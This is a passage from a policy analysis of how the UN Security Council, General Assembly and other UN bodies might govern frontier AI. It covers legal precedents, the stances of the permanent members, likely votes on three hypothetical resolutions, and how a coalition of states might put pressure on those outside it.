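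No court routinely reviews Council resolutions. At the conference that drafted the Charter, governments declined to give the ICJ final authority to interpret it. The ICJ said in 1962 that each UN body must therefore determine its own powers, at least at first, and that it would presume their acts to be valid. The ICJ can still consider a resolution when a lawsuit between states depends on it, or when the General Assembly asks for an advisory opinion, which is not binding. A state that objected to an AI resolution could wait years for a ruling and might never get one.

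Political opposition often constrains the Council more than law does. In 2002 the United States persuaded the Council to use Chapter VII to shield certain peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court for a year, although the resolution identified no real threat to the peace. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa protested in a joint letter, and many other states also objected. The Council renewed the measure once, but in 2004 the United States gave up on a second renewal because it lacked the votes.

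### The illustrative resolution, clause by clause

These precedents give the six paragraphs of the illustrative resolution very different degrees of support.

Paragraph 1, the threat finding, is fairly secure legally because it is narrow. The drafters should still name specific dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on other states' networks. Doing so would connect the finding to earlier ones and make it harder for a later Council to interpret it more broadly.

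The licence in paragraph 2 follows the method of Resolution 1540, since states would pass the laws and run the system. But it would require permission for peaceful commercial work, and the Council has never set a technical threshold like 10²⁶ operations for a civilian industry. The high threshold helps, because few companies would need a licence. The paragraph has two gaps. It covers only training on a state's territory, while Resolution 1373 also covers nationals abroad. And a government might argue that an order to forbid "anyone" to train without a licence did not cover its own armed forces. Adding "including its own agencies" would remove the doubt, but would make the text harder for the permanent members to accept.

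Paragraph 3 combines a modest duty to register large data centres with a radical one to accept international inspection. States could register data centres in much the same way as they account for nuclear materials under Resolution 1540. Inspection has a much weaker precedent. The Council forced Iraq to admit weapons inspectors after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, but it has never required every state to accept them. Article 41 is open-ended enough to permit such a rule, but critics could reasonably argue that the rule is disproportionate for countries that have done nothing wrong. The Council could begin with reports from each state and send inspectors only where those reports left serious doubts.

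The incident reports in paragraph 4 raise the fewest legal problems. Resolution 1373 already requires states to warn one another of terrorist attacks, and a duty to report AI intrusions would not restrict research. The duty to preserve full agent traces is more legally sensitive because the traces may contain users' private messages. The text should let states limit who can see the traces, or courts like those in the Kadi case may object.

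Article 29 lets the Council set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs, so it can create the committee and expert group in paragraph 5. Expert panels already investigate breaches of its sanctions. The illustrative text allows the experts only to advise on the compute threshold, so the Council would keep the power to change it. If the experts could lower the threshold themselves, they would be making law for every state, and the legal objections would be much stronger.

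Paragraph 6 is the most vulnerable because of how its sanctions would start, not because it bans supplies. Article 39 requires the Council itself to decide that a threat exists, but under this paragraph the experts' finding of a breach would start the sanctions without another vote. Resolution 2231 offers some support for this approach, since a complaint by one party to the nuclear deal could start the process of restoring sanctions on Iran. But that mechanism applied to one country and restored measures the Council had already imposed on it. To reduce the problem, the Council could determine in advance that a serious, uncorrected breach is a threat to the peace, and give itself time to stop the sanctions before they began.

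The sanctions would not legally bind Taiwan, the main source of AI processors, because it is not a UN member. It might comply anyway, as it did when it banned trade with North Korea in 2017. A complete ban on data-centre services could also shut down hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the breach. The Council now routinely exempts humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and it would need a similar exemption here to keep the penalty proportionate.

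## Would the permanent members let a resolution pass?

Even a resolution that raised no legal objections would need nine votes and no veto. The Council has never voted on a draft about frontier AI, but its members have explained their views at five formal meetings since 2023. Russia has also vetoed two drafts, one on climate change and one on weapons in space, for reasons that could apply to AI.

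### Five meetings and no rules

The United Kingdom called the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting, which produced no text. China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia's deputy ambassador doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all and preferred to leave it to specialists in other forums.

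The second meeting, which the United States called in December 2024, also produced no text. Later that month the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. His government had asked members how the Council could use its existing tools against the misuse of AI. Slovenia suggested regular briefings on the subject, according to the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington. The Council adopted nothing, but on 31 December, the last day of its term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The other eleven Council members, including four of the five permanent members, did not join it. The signatories promised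 to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work and urged other states to help anticipate and assess the risks, but took no position on how anyone should govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes the careful wording to disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

On 2 September 2026 Council members discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts at an informal interactive dialogue, a private meeting that leaves no official record. The NYU Center on International Cooperation considers this topic the least contested starting point for the Council, because it concerns the UN's own tools and places no limits on anyone else's.

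Three weeks later, on 23 September, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Council heard from the company heads and Yoshua Bengio but reached no agreement. Latvia's open debate on 24 November was mostly about war. President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired it, and the briefers came from the Red Cross, Microsoft and a peace institute, VietnamPlus reports. The most concrete result of the autumn was the informal expert group on technology, which first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

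The meetings have moved closer to frontier AI, but they are weak evidence that a resolution could pass. Calling a meeting is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it, and a government can attend without accepting that the Council should do anything. The NYU Center on International Cooperation judges that the permanent members lack the consensus even to create a new Council body on AI or to make AI a standing agenda item. Both would be much smaller steps than a binding rule.

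### Where the permanent members stand

The American position has hardened since 2024. The United States was promoting international work on AI when Blinken's State Department hosted the December 2024 meeting. Nine months later, its representative rejected centralised control by international bodies and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. In September 2026, Michael Kratsios told the Council that the speed of AI progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with "new global governance structures", dpa-AFX reports.

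These statements leave some room for a resolution. Kratsios accepts international cooperation on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A resolution that required every state to pass its own law would suit him better than one that created an international regulator. In his speech to the General Assembly in September 2025, Donald Trump also promised an American-led effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The administration therefore objects mainly to international control of AI companies, not to every international rule that mentions AI.

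Of the permanent members, China sounds the most in favour of UN rules. In 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council that it was "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance" and that the UN should be the main channel for it, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). A year later Ambassador Fu Cong called for a consensus-based global system, with technical standards and emergency measures, as soon as possible, according to the Russian technology site CNews, which cites Politico. He also said that technology companies should accept legal regulation and oversight by the public.

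Fu mainly objected to exclusion. He attacked the "small circles" that some countries form in technology and said that forcing others to choose sides would split technical standards and endanger global security, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). In November he warned the Council against stretching national security too far and erecting barriers to technology, El Balad reports. He did not name the American controls on chip exports, but his description fits both them and the chip sanctions in the illustrative resolution.

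China's support may be less firm than it sounds. A system based on consensus would let China refuse any rule it disliked, and a Council that "assists" need not give orders. China has also risked little by supporting UN rules so far, because the United States has been certain to block them. Nobody knows how China would vote on a resolution that sent inspectors into Chinese data centres.

Russia has objected the most consistently to Council work on AI. In 2025 it repeated that this would duplicate work elsewhere, and it has worried that the Council would pre-empt the outcome of talks on autonomous weapons and digital security. In September 2026 its deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls. But Russia supports some binding rules on technology. According to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*, Russia asked for legally binding rules on digital security in July 2026,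 while most Western governments, led by the United States, wanted voluntary ones. They were meeting at the first full session of a permanent UN forum on digital security that the General Assembly had created. Russia's objection to Council work is therefore partly about who writes the rules. In a forum open to every state, it can look for allies that it lacks in a Council of fifteen.

France has made the clearest case for a Council role. In September 2026, it argued that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibilities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI, Xinhua reports. But press accounts of the meeting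 mention no French draft resolution, although France held the presidency and could easily have circulated one.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the same meeting that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people. He wanted rigorous testing of frontier models, more government access to what companies are doing, and stronger defences against AI-enabled incidents (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He hoped for a single set of global principles and standards, and linked this work to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also praised Britain's AI Security Institute for working "hand in glove" with the United States. Britain would probably support a resolution, but it depends on American companies for access to their models and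 might not press for a vote against Washington's wishes.

Neither France nor the United Kingdom has used its veto since 1989. Their influence over an AI resolution would come mainly from drafting it and finding votes for it.

### The elected members and the fear of technology denial

If the United States, China and Russia all abstained on a draft, its sponsors would need the votes of France, the United Kingdom and seven of the ten elected members. Many of the elected members have almost no frontier AI.

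These countries are interested in AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that speakers mentioned it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. In the Council's 2025 debate, Panama urgently asked for an international regulatory framework covering both development and deployment. Greece's prime minister wanted the Council to govern AI as it once dealt with nuclear weapons. Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for global rules to limit the harm that a few countries and companies could do to everyone else.

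Developing countries also fear that AI rules will keep them poor. Somalia's president warned the Council of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. India, which is not on the Council in 2026, complained in November about "technology denial" and about states that use export controls and licensing to get ahead of rivals, according to ETV Bharat. It wants developing countries to have a say in how others build and regulate AI, rather than be mere consumers.

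Both groups of concerns point towards rules, but of different kinds. Most of these governments would welcome a duty on American and Chinese companies to test their models. They would see a licence that only rich companies could afford, or a ban on chip sales, as the kind of denial that India described. Sponsors could offer them access to chips, training or permitted models in return for support. China has been building goodwill this way through a group of states interested in AI capacity-building, which has met for two years and trained officials from other countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*.

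A resolution will become harder to pass when five elected members, including Denmark, Greece and Panama, leave the Council at the end of December 2026. France will then be the only signatory of the 2025 joint statement still on the Council, though Latvia, a co-founder of the expert group, stays for another year.

### The climate and space vetoes

Ireland and Niger brought the first draft resolution on climate change and security to a vote on 13 December 2021. It would have asked the UN Secretary-General to take climate-related security risks into account in preventing conflicts and to report on them within two years. It set no limits on emissions, and more than 110 UN members co-sponsored it. Twelve Council members voted in favour, India voted against, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

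Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one, distract the Council from the real causes of conflict, and give it a pretext to treat almost any country as a danger to peace. India said climate change belonged in the UN climate treaty, where every state takes part and rich countries had made promises they had yet to keep.

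Opponents of an AI resolution could repeat nearly all of this argument, citing the General Assembly's AI dialogue in place of the climate treaty. Supporters would have one advantage, because harm from AI can be sudden and investigators may be able to trace it to one company or state, whereas the link between warming and a particular war is usually disputed. But the climate draft failed even though it asked for little more than reports.

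The United States and Japan proposed the second draft. It restated the Outer Space Treaty's 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons of mass destruction designed to be placed there. On 24 April 2024 thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Two months earlier, American officials had accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied.

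Nebenzia called the vote a cynical ploy. He argued that Russia was already bound by the treaty and that a text covering only weapons of mass destruction ignored every other weapon states might put in space. Russia and China proposed an amendment against all weapons in space, but it fell two votes short, with seven members in favor, seven against and one abstaining.

The space vote shows that even a narrow draft can fail. Russia blocked a text that mostly repeated a duty it had already accepted, because it saw the text as an accusation. It also attacked the draft as too narrow, which made the sponsors look as if they had something to hide. An AI draft from Washington or Beijing alone could easily meet the same response.

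China abstained both times. Between 2000 and 2024 it never vetoed a draft without Russia, which suggests that it dislikes vetoing alone. If sponsors won over the United States and Russia, China might therefore at least abstain, provided the text left Chinese companies reasonably free.

### Three drafts and how the vote might go

No government has said how it would vote on a specific AI resolution, so the assessments below are inferences from speeches and past votes. They assume the Council's 2026 membership. All three drafts would bind states under Chapter VII.

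The least ambitious draft would address biological weapons developed with AI. It would require every state to criminalize using AI to develop such weapons. States would also have to make developers test their most capable models for this danger and guard against it before release. Each state would write and enforce its own laws, as under Resolution 1540. Dario Amodei proposed a ban of this kind to the Council, and France has linked AI to biological risk.

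A resolution should comfortably get nine votes. The Council has passed general laws on two subjects before, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, both times unanimously. Sponsors would have to be careful with the evidence, though. When UN officials briefed the Council in 2026 on Islamic State's use of advanced AI, they spoke of recruitment and radicalisation, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026). But the biological weapons threat is mostly about what future models could let terrorists do.

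The United States could vote for this draft as part of Trump's effort on biological weapons, or abstain if the duty to test models looked too much like regulation. Russia is more likely to veto it. In 2022, Russia asked the Council to investigate its claim that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the three Western permanent members voted against and ten states abstained. Russia might demand a similar inquiry in return for its vote, or treat the draft as an American attempt to change the subject. If the sponsors avoided accusations and included a few developing countries, Russia would probably abstain or vote in favour.

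Even agreement in principle could take months. El Balad reports that Resolution 2832, on digital technology and children in armed conflict, passed only after members argued for months about how far it should address technology, what it would cost and how the UN should work with technology companies. In September 2026 the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over its wording on new technology and specific groups, according to Global Issues.

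The second draft would require states to make AI developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. This fits the briefers' requests, the British wish for transparency, and China's calls for emergency response and cross-border cooperation. If the United States and Russia both abstained, sponsors would need France, the United Kingdom, China and six of the ten elected members. Denmark, Greece, Latvia and Panama look likely to agree. Sponsors would then need only two of the other six, and poorer countries have a direct interest in a warning that requires little of them.

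A resolution's chances would depend heavily on who received the reports. Sending them to a committee of all Council members would regularly inform China and Russia of failures at American laboratories, and the present US administration would almost certainly veto that. It might accept a duty to notify only the state whose systems an AI agent had entered, since it has already agreed to an incident channel with China. OpenAI and Anthropic support incident reporting, which would make it harder for the administration to argue that the rule would harm American companies.

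Russia would probably say the new digital-security forum should handle incidents. Governments would also want to exclude their own cyber operations, so the draft would have to define an incident as something the developer did not intend. A non-binding version would be easier to pass, and the United States could present it as sharing best practice.

The third draft would limit training as the illustrative resolution does. The United States would veto it, because it closely matches what Kratsios told the Council his government rejects. Russia would also have a reason to veto it, because it wants states to decide such controls for themselves. China could abstain and let the other two take the blame, but if they dropped their objections, China would have to decide whether to admit inspectors and accept a possible ban on chip supplies.

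This draft might fail even without a veto. If France, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and Panama voted for it, it would have six of the nine votes it needs. Counting on France and the United Kingdom is generous, because both have AI companies and armed forces that use AI. The other three votes would have to come from Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan and Somalia, and several of these would worry about losing access to technology or offending Washington.

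| | AI-made biological weapons | Incident reporting | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For or abstains | Abstains if only the affected state gets the report; otherwise veto | Veto |
| China | For | For or abstains | Abstains or veto |
| Russia | For or abstains; veto if it feels accused | Abstains; some risk of a veto | Veto |
| France | For | For | For, perhaps with a military exemption |
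| United Kingdom | For | For | For or abstains |
| Elected members | Nearly all for | Six or more for | About four for |
| Likely result | Passes after long talks | Passes only in a weak form | Fails, perhaps without nine votes |

These prospects are discouraging for anyone who fears loss of control, because the draft most likely to pass concerns terrorists and the one that would restrain the leading developers has almost no chance at present. Incident reporting is the most useful measure on loss of control that the Council might realistically adopt, but people would learn about a dangerous system only after it had caused an incident.

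These estimates could soon be out of date. The United States went from hosting an AI meeting to rejecting international control in nine months, after a change of president, and another president could reverse the policy. A serious incident might change more governments' minds at once, as the attacks of September 2001 did, but a shared disaster doesn't guarantee quick agreement. In 2020 the Council took more than three months to agree on its first resolution about COVID-19, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization.

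### Rules that exempt the permanent members

The most likely way to get a stronger text past the veto is to exempt the states that hold that power. The Council did this in 2005, when it referred the conflict in Darfur to the International Criminal Court. The United States opposed the court's authority over citizens of states that had not joined it, so the drafters added a paragraph exempting personnel from those states, other than Sudan, for their acts in operations authorised by the Council or the African Union. The resolution passed by eleven votes to none, with the United States, China, Algeria and Brazil abstaining. Resolution 1540, which exempts state arsenals, is another precedent.

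An AI resolution could copy either model. It could exempt the permanent members by name, or indirectly by exempting any state that already had a "national system of oversight" for frontier AI. Or it could cover companies everywhere but exempt governments' own military and intelligence projects. Exempting whole states would be far more damaging than exempting only these projects.

Suppose that eight of the ten AI projects in the earlier example, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe and about 18% together, are in the United States and China. If the resolution exempted both countries and stopped the other two projects, the combined chance would fall only to about 15% (1 − 0.98⁸). If it exempted just two military projects and stopped the other eight, the chance would fall to about 4%. These figures are invented, but the real distribution is similarly uneven. The UN's scientific panel has expressed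 concern that most AI models come from the United States and China, according to a Russian summary on Mail.ru of the panel's first report.

If each project instead had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, neither version would help much, because two exempt projects alone would make a catastrophe 99% likely.

A resolution that exempted only state projects could still reduce misuse, because terrorists are more likely to use a commercial or downloadable model than a secret military one. If developers in Texas and Hangzhou had to test such models for biological risks, the rule would cover most of what a terrorist could obtain. A resolution that exempted whole countries would not cover those developers, so it would protect almost nobody.

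Commercial and military AI are hard to separate in practice because a company may sell the same model to the public and to an army. Russia has complained, Kommersant reports, that the largest technology companies are deeply involved in their home countries' military industries, and it would certainly raise this if American developers claimed a military exemption. Drafters could reduce the problem by exempting uses instead of companies. A developer would then have to obey the rule for any model it sold or released to civilians, even if an army also used it. Experiments inside a secret programme would remain exempt, including some of those in which outsiders would find it hardest to notice a loss of control.

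An exemption could also lose votes. Resolution 1540 mainly restrained groups that most governments already opposed. But a rule that let American and Chinese companies keep training models while it stopped an Indian or Brazilian competitor would confirm other countries' fears of being denied the technology. The permanent members would need to offer something in return, such as access to tested models and computing power, and an end date for the exemption. It would then lapse unless the Council renewed it, which would again take nine votes.

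## What other UN bodies can do if the Council is blocked

If a permanent member vetoed a draft resolution on AI, the General Assembly would have to meet within ten working days to debate the matter. This requirement comes from Resolution 76/262, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in April 2022. The state that cast the veto gets priority on the speakers' list so that it can explain its decision, but it does not have to attend, and the Assembly does not have to adopt anything.

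Russia's 2024 veto of a resolution on weapons in space led to one of these debates twelve days later. By the end of the year, the Assembly had passed its own resolution against weapons of mass destruction in space. Russia had to defend its vote before every UN member but took on no new obligations. A debate on an AI veto would be more awkward for China, which says it wants UN rules, than for the United States, which already publicly rejects them.

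### Recommending sanctions under Uniting for Peace

The Assembly can go further under Resolution 377 of November 1950, known as "Uniting for Peace". If a veto stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly may recommend "collective measures" to UN members. The Council had authorised help for South Korea in the summer of 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. When the Soviet ambassador returned in August, the United States looked for a way around his veto, which led to the resolution.

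If the Assembly is not sitting, it can meet within 24 hours in an emergency special session. A majority of UN members can call one, and so can any nine members of the Council, because that vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed. Britain and France voted against calling the first such session in 1956, after they had attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, but could not block it. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. British and French troops left within two months, largely because the United States put pressure on Britain's currency. A recommendation aimed at American AI developers would have no comparable power behind it.

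Resolution 377 mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A dangerous training run would normally count only as a threat to the peace, so under the resolution the Assembly could recommend an embargo on AI chips but not an attack on a data centre.

A fairly close precedent for an embargo dates from May 1951. After China entered the Korean War, the Assembly recommended that every state stop sending arms, petroleum and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. The United States and its allies complied, but the Soviet bloc did not. In 1962 the Assembly asked members to boycott South African goods because of apartheid, and South Africa's main trading partners ignored it. The Council did not make even an arms embargo on South Africa compulsory until 1977. An Assembly embargo therefore mostly helps willing states act together. It gives them less legal protection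 than a Council order, because a recommendation does not override their trade treaties.

The Assembly's response to the invasion of Ukraine suggests a more promising use of the procedure. In March 2022 an emergency session voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not. That November the Assembly recommended that states set up a register of the damage, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, created one the following year. A coalition could run a register of AI incidents in the same way. The Assembly's endorsement, which no permanent member could veto, would make the register seem less exclusive.

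### Treaties negotiated through the Assembly

The Assembly can also call a conference to write a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. If the conference can decide by vote, no single state can block the text.

The Assembly used this method to ban nuclear weapons. It voted in December 2016 to open negotiations, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021 after fifty ratifications. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not obliged anyone to dismantle a warhead. The United States, the United Kingdom and France said at the outset that they would never join. Supporters hope the treaty will make the weapons shameful to own, and it may have had some effect on investors.

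An AI treaty could easily end up the same way, with fifty states that have no frontier developers banning superintelligence among themselves. Such a treaty would mostly be a statement of disapproval, though it would have some practical value if its members included a country such as the Netherlands or South Korea, which could stop supplying forbidden projects elsewhere.

Drafters could instead keep the treaty from entering into force until the states that matter most have ratified it, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does. India blocked that treaty's text in 1996 at a Geneva conference that worked by consensus, so Australia took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so thirty years later it is still not in force, although its monitoring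 network is running.

An AI treaty might suffer the same delay if it required American and Chinese ratification, and might leave both countries out if it did not. A two-stage treaty could reduce the problem. Members would report incidents and test models as soon as it entered into force, and limits on training would begin once the United States and China had joined.

Speed is also a problem. The nuclear ban took about half a year to negotiate and another three and a half years to enter into force, whereas Dario Amodei expects enormously powerful AI systems within a year or two. Consensus talks can take much longer. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and in November 2026 they postponed the discussion until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

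### Asking the International Court of Justice

The Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question. In 1994, over the objections of the United States, Russia, Britain and France, it asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. In 1996 the judges could not decide whether using them would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake, but they agreed unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith.

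The Court's climate opinion of July 2025 is a better model for AI. The Assembly had asked what international law requires states to do to protect the climate. The judges answered that states must take proper care to prevent significant harm to it, that this includes regulating private companies, and that a state which fails to do so may owe compensation. The Assembly could similarly ask what a government must do to stop companies on its territory from developing AI systems that harm other countries.

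A similar answer would have helped Australia argue, after the Medicare intrusion, that the United States was legally obliged to supervise the developer even though no AI treaty existed. But neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so Australia would probably have had to argue this through diplomacy. Judges are also unlikely to set a compute threshold or say how much risk of losing control is too much. The climate opinion took 28 months from the Assembly's request, even though the judges could draw on decades of settled science and several climate treaties.

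An advisory opinion can strengthen an existing majority without changing the behaviour of the state it concerns. In July 2024 the Court found Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory unlawful. UA.News' *UN General Assembly demands Israel end unlawful presence* reports that the Assembly again demanded that Israel leave in December 2026, by 151 votes to 8, and that a similar text also won 151 votes the year before. Palestine's ambassador relied on the Court's opinion in the 2026 debate, but Israel has not left.

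### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

None of these procedures has yet produced anything on frontier AI. The Assembly has instead created two bodies that can inform governments and bring them together: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It set up both by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to Spain's foreign ministry, and limited them to non-military AI.

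The Panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they must use existing research to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They can say what the evidence suggests but may not prescribe policy. They have no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, so they depend heavily on what developers and outside researchers publish.

The United States called the Panel an overreach and asked for a recorded vote on its members in February 2026. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, the UN reported. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, according to AP (2026).

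The Panel has since published its first report and a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the brief came out in September 2026, about two months after the attack. That is fast for a UN body. The brief gave every government, including those with no AI experts of their own, the same account of the incident just before the Council met.

The Dialogue is where governments are supposed to discuss the Panel's findings. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that speakers at the Dialogue's launch in September 2025 discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects but not its military uses. The Dialogue's first full session was in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027.

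Governments weakened the Dialogue before it began. An earlier draft of its terms called for them to negotiate a declaration on priorities for international AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The final version only asks the co-chairs of the second session to hold consultations on "common understandings". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 UN agreement. Both the Panel and the Dialogue rely on voluntary funding, so they could run short of money if donors lose interest.

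Even so, the Panel could help either route. A Council majority could cite its reports when finding a threat to the peace, and a coalition could use them to decide which risks to test for. Governments that distrust American companies or Chinese officials may be more willing to believe the Panel's forty scientists, whom the Assembly appointed.

### The committee vote of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft about these two bodies. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Kommersant reports 42 abstentions and says the full Assembly will take up the draft in December. News reports up to 2 December mention no Assembly vote. The result there will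 probably be similar, because the same states vote in both.

The draft is mild and contains no limits on frontier AI. Its title expresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue, and its thirteen paragraphs affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and call for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, China and India voted for it.

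Western states objected mainly to how Russia had handled the draft. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mostly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote proved the text lacked consensus. According to EconoTimes, only the United States objected to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

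Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed these arguments as tricks to delay important decisions. He said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few countries and corporations. Some of the states that did not vote against the draft also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the 2027 session.

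Most Western governments had supported the Panel in February, so their votes in November reflect their views on Russia and UN procedure more than their views on AI. The sponsor of a draft affects how states vote. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe AI that had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to the Morning Star. A draft on AI safety from a country such as Brazil or Kenya would probably do better than one from Russia or the United States.

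The vote on the Russian draft suggests that it would be hard to use the Assembly in place of the Council. An economic text needs only a simple majority, but a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the states voting yes or no. The draft got 79 yes votes and 57 no votes, or 58% in favor. To reach two-thirds against the same 57 opponents, it would have needed 114 yes votes, so 35 of the 47 states that abstained would have had to support it. The opponents included the United States, home to Nvidia, and the European Union, home to ASML. A chip embargo would achieve little without those companies.

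A large majority would not solve the problem of compliance either. According to the UN, the Assembly voted 118 to 9 in late 2025, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over AI in nuclear command systems. Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, although the last three had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those three apparently preferred to make that promise on their own terms, and they may feel the same about frontier AI.

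### What a Secretary-General can add

On the day of the committee vote, António Guterres asked the Security Council for more than the Russian draft did. Xinhua reports that he wants common baselines for frontier AI that would lead to a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". He wants governments to build the framework through the Panel and the Dialogue, and said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

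The proposal does not specify who would do the overseeing. The Panel cannot, because its present mandate does not give it the access to models and data centres needed to verify developers' claims. A new agency could do it if governments agreed to give it that access and paid for it. The UN would struggle to fund one. Members owed a record $1.57 billion to its regular budget at the end of 2025, and Guterres warned that the UN might run out of cash by July 2026, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026).

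Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council, without any government's permission, any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. Dag Hammarskjöld used it over the Congo in July 1960, and the Council agreed to send a peacekeeping force within about a day. António Guterres used it over Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a draft calling for a ceasefire. Article 99 can bring a crisis before the Council quickly, but it does not prevent a permanent member from vetoing a response.

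The Council already holds meetings on AI, so a general warning under Article 99 would add little. Article 99 would be more useful after a serious incident that the government responsible wanted to keep quiet. The Secretary-General could then present the Panel's evidence and ask for a specific response, such as an investigation.

Guterres has given states a year to agree on a framework, but his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be in office for almost all of that year. The new Secretary-General may care less about AI or have a different plan. Any permanent member can also veto a second term, so a new Secretary-General has a reason to be careful about accusing an American or Chinese developer.

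## Would enough states join a coalition, and could they put pressure on the rest?

A coalition could not order states to join, so each government would have to decide that it was better off as a member. Even a government that fears advanced AI may prefer to stay out, because it would benefit from other countries restraining their developers without having to restrain its own.

### Ten states and the cost of restraint

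Suppose ten equal states are deciding whether to restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 5 units of benefit, in growth or military strength, and gives every state, including itself, 1 unit in added safety. If all ten restrain their developers, each gains 10 and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. A state that then leaves still gains 9 from the others and loses nothing, so it is better off by 4. It would gain the same 4 by leaving however many others took part, because its own restraint always loses it 5 and gives it back only 1. All ten therefore stay out and gain nothing, though each would prefer the full agreement.

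Members can change this by punishing outsiders. Suppose each member imposes a cost of 0.6 on every outsider, perhaps by refusing to sell it chips. A state deciding whether to join then faces these results:

| Other states already in | Result if it joins | Result if it stays out, without penalties | Result if it stays out, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
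| 7 | 3 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 3.6 |

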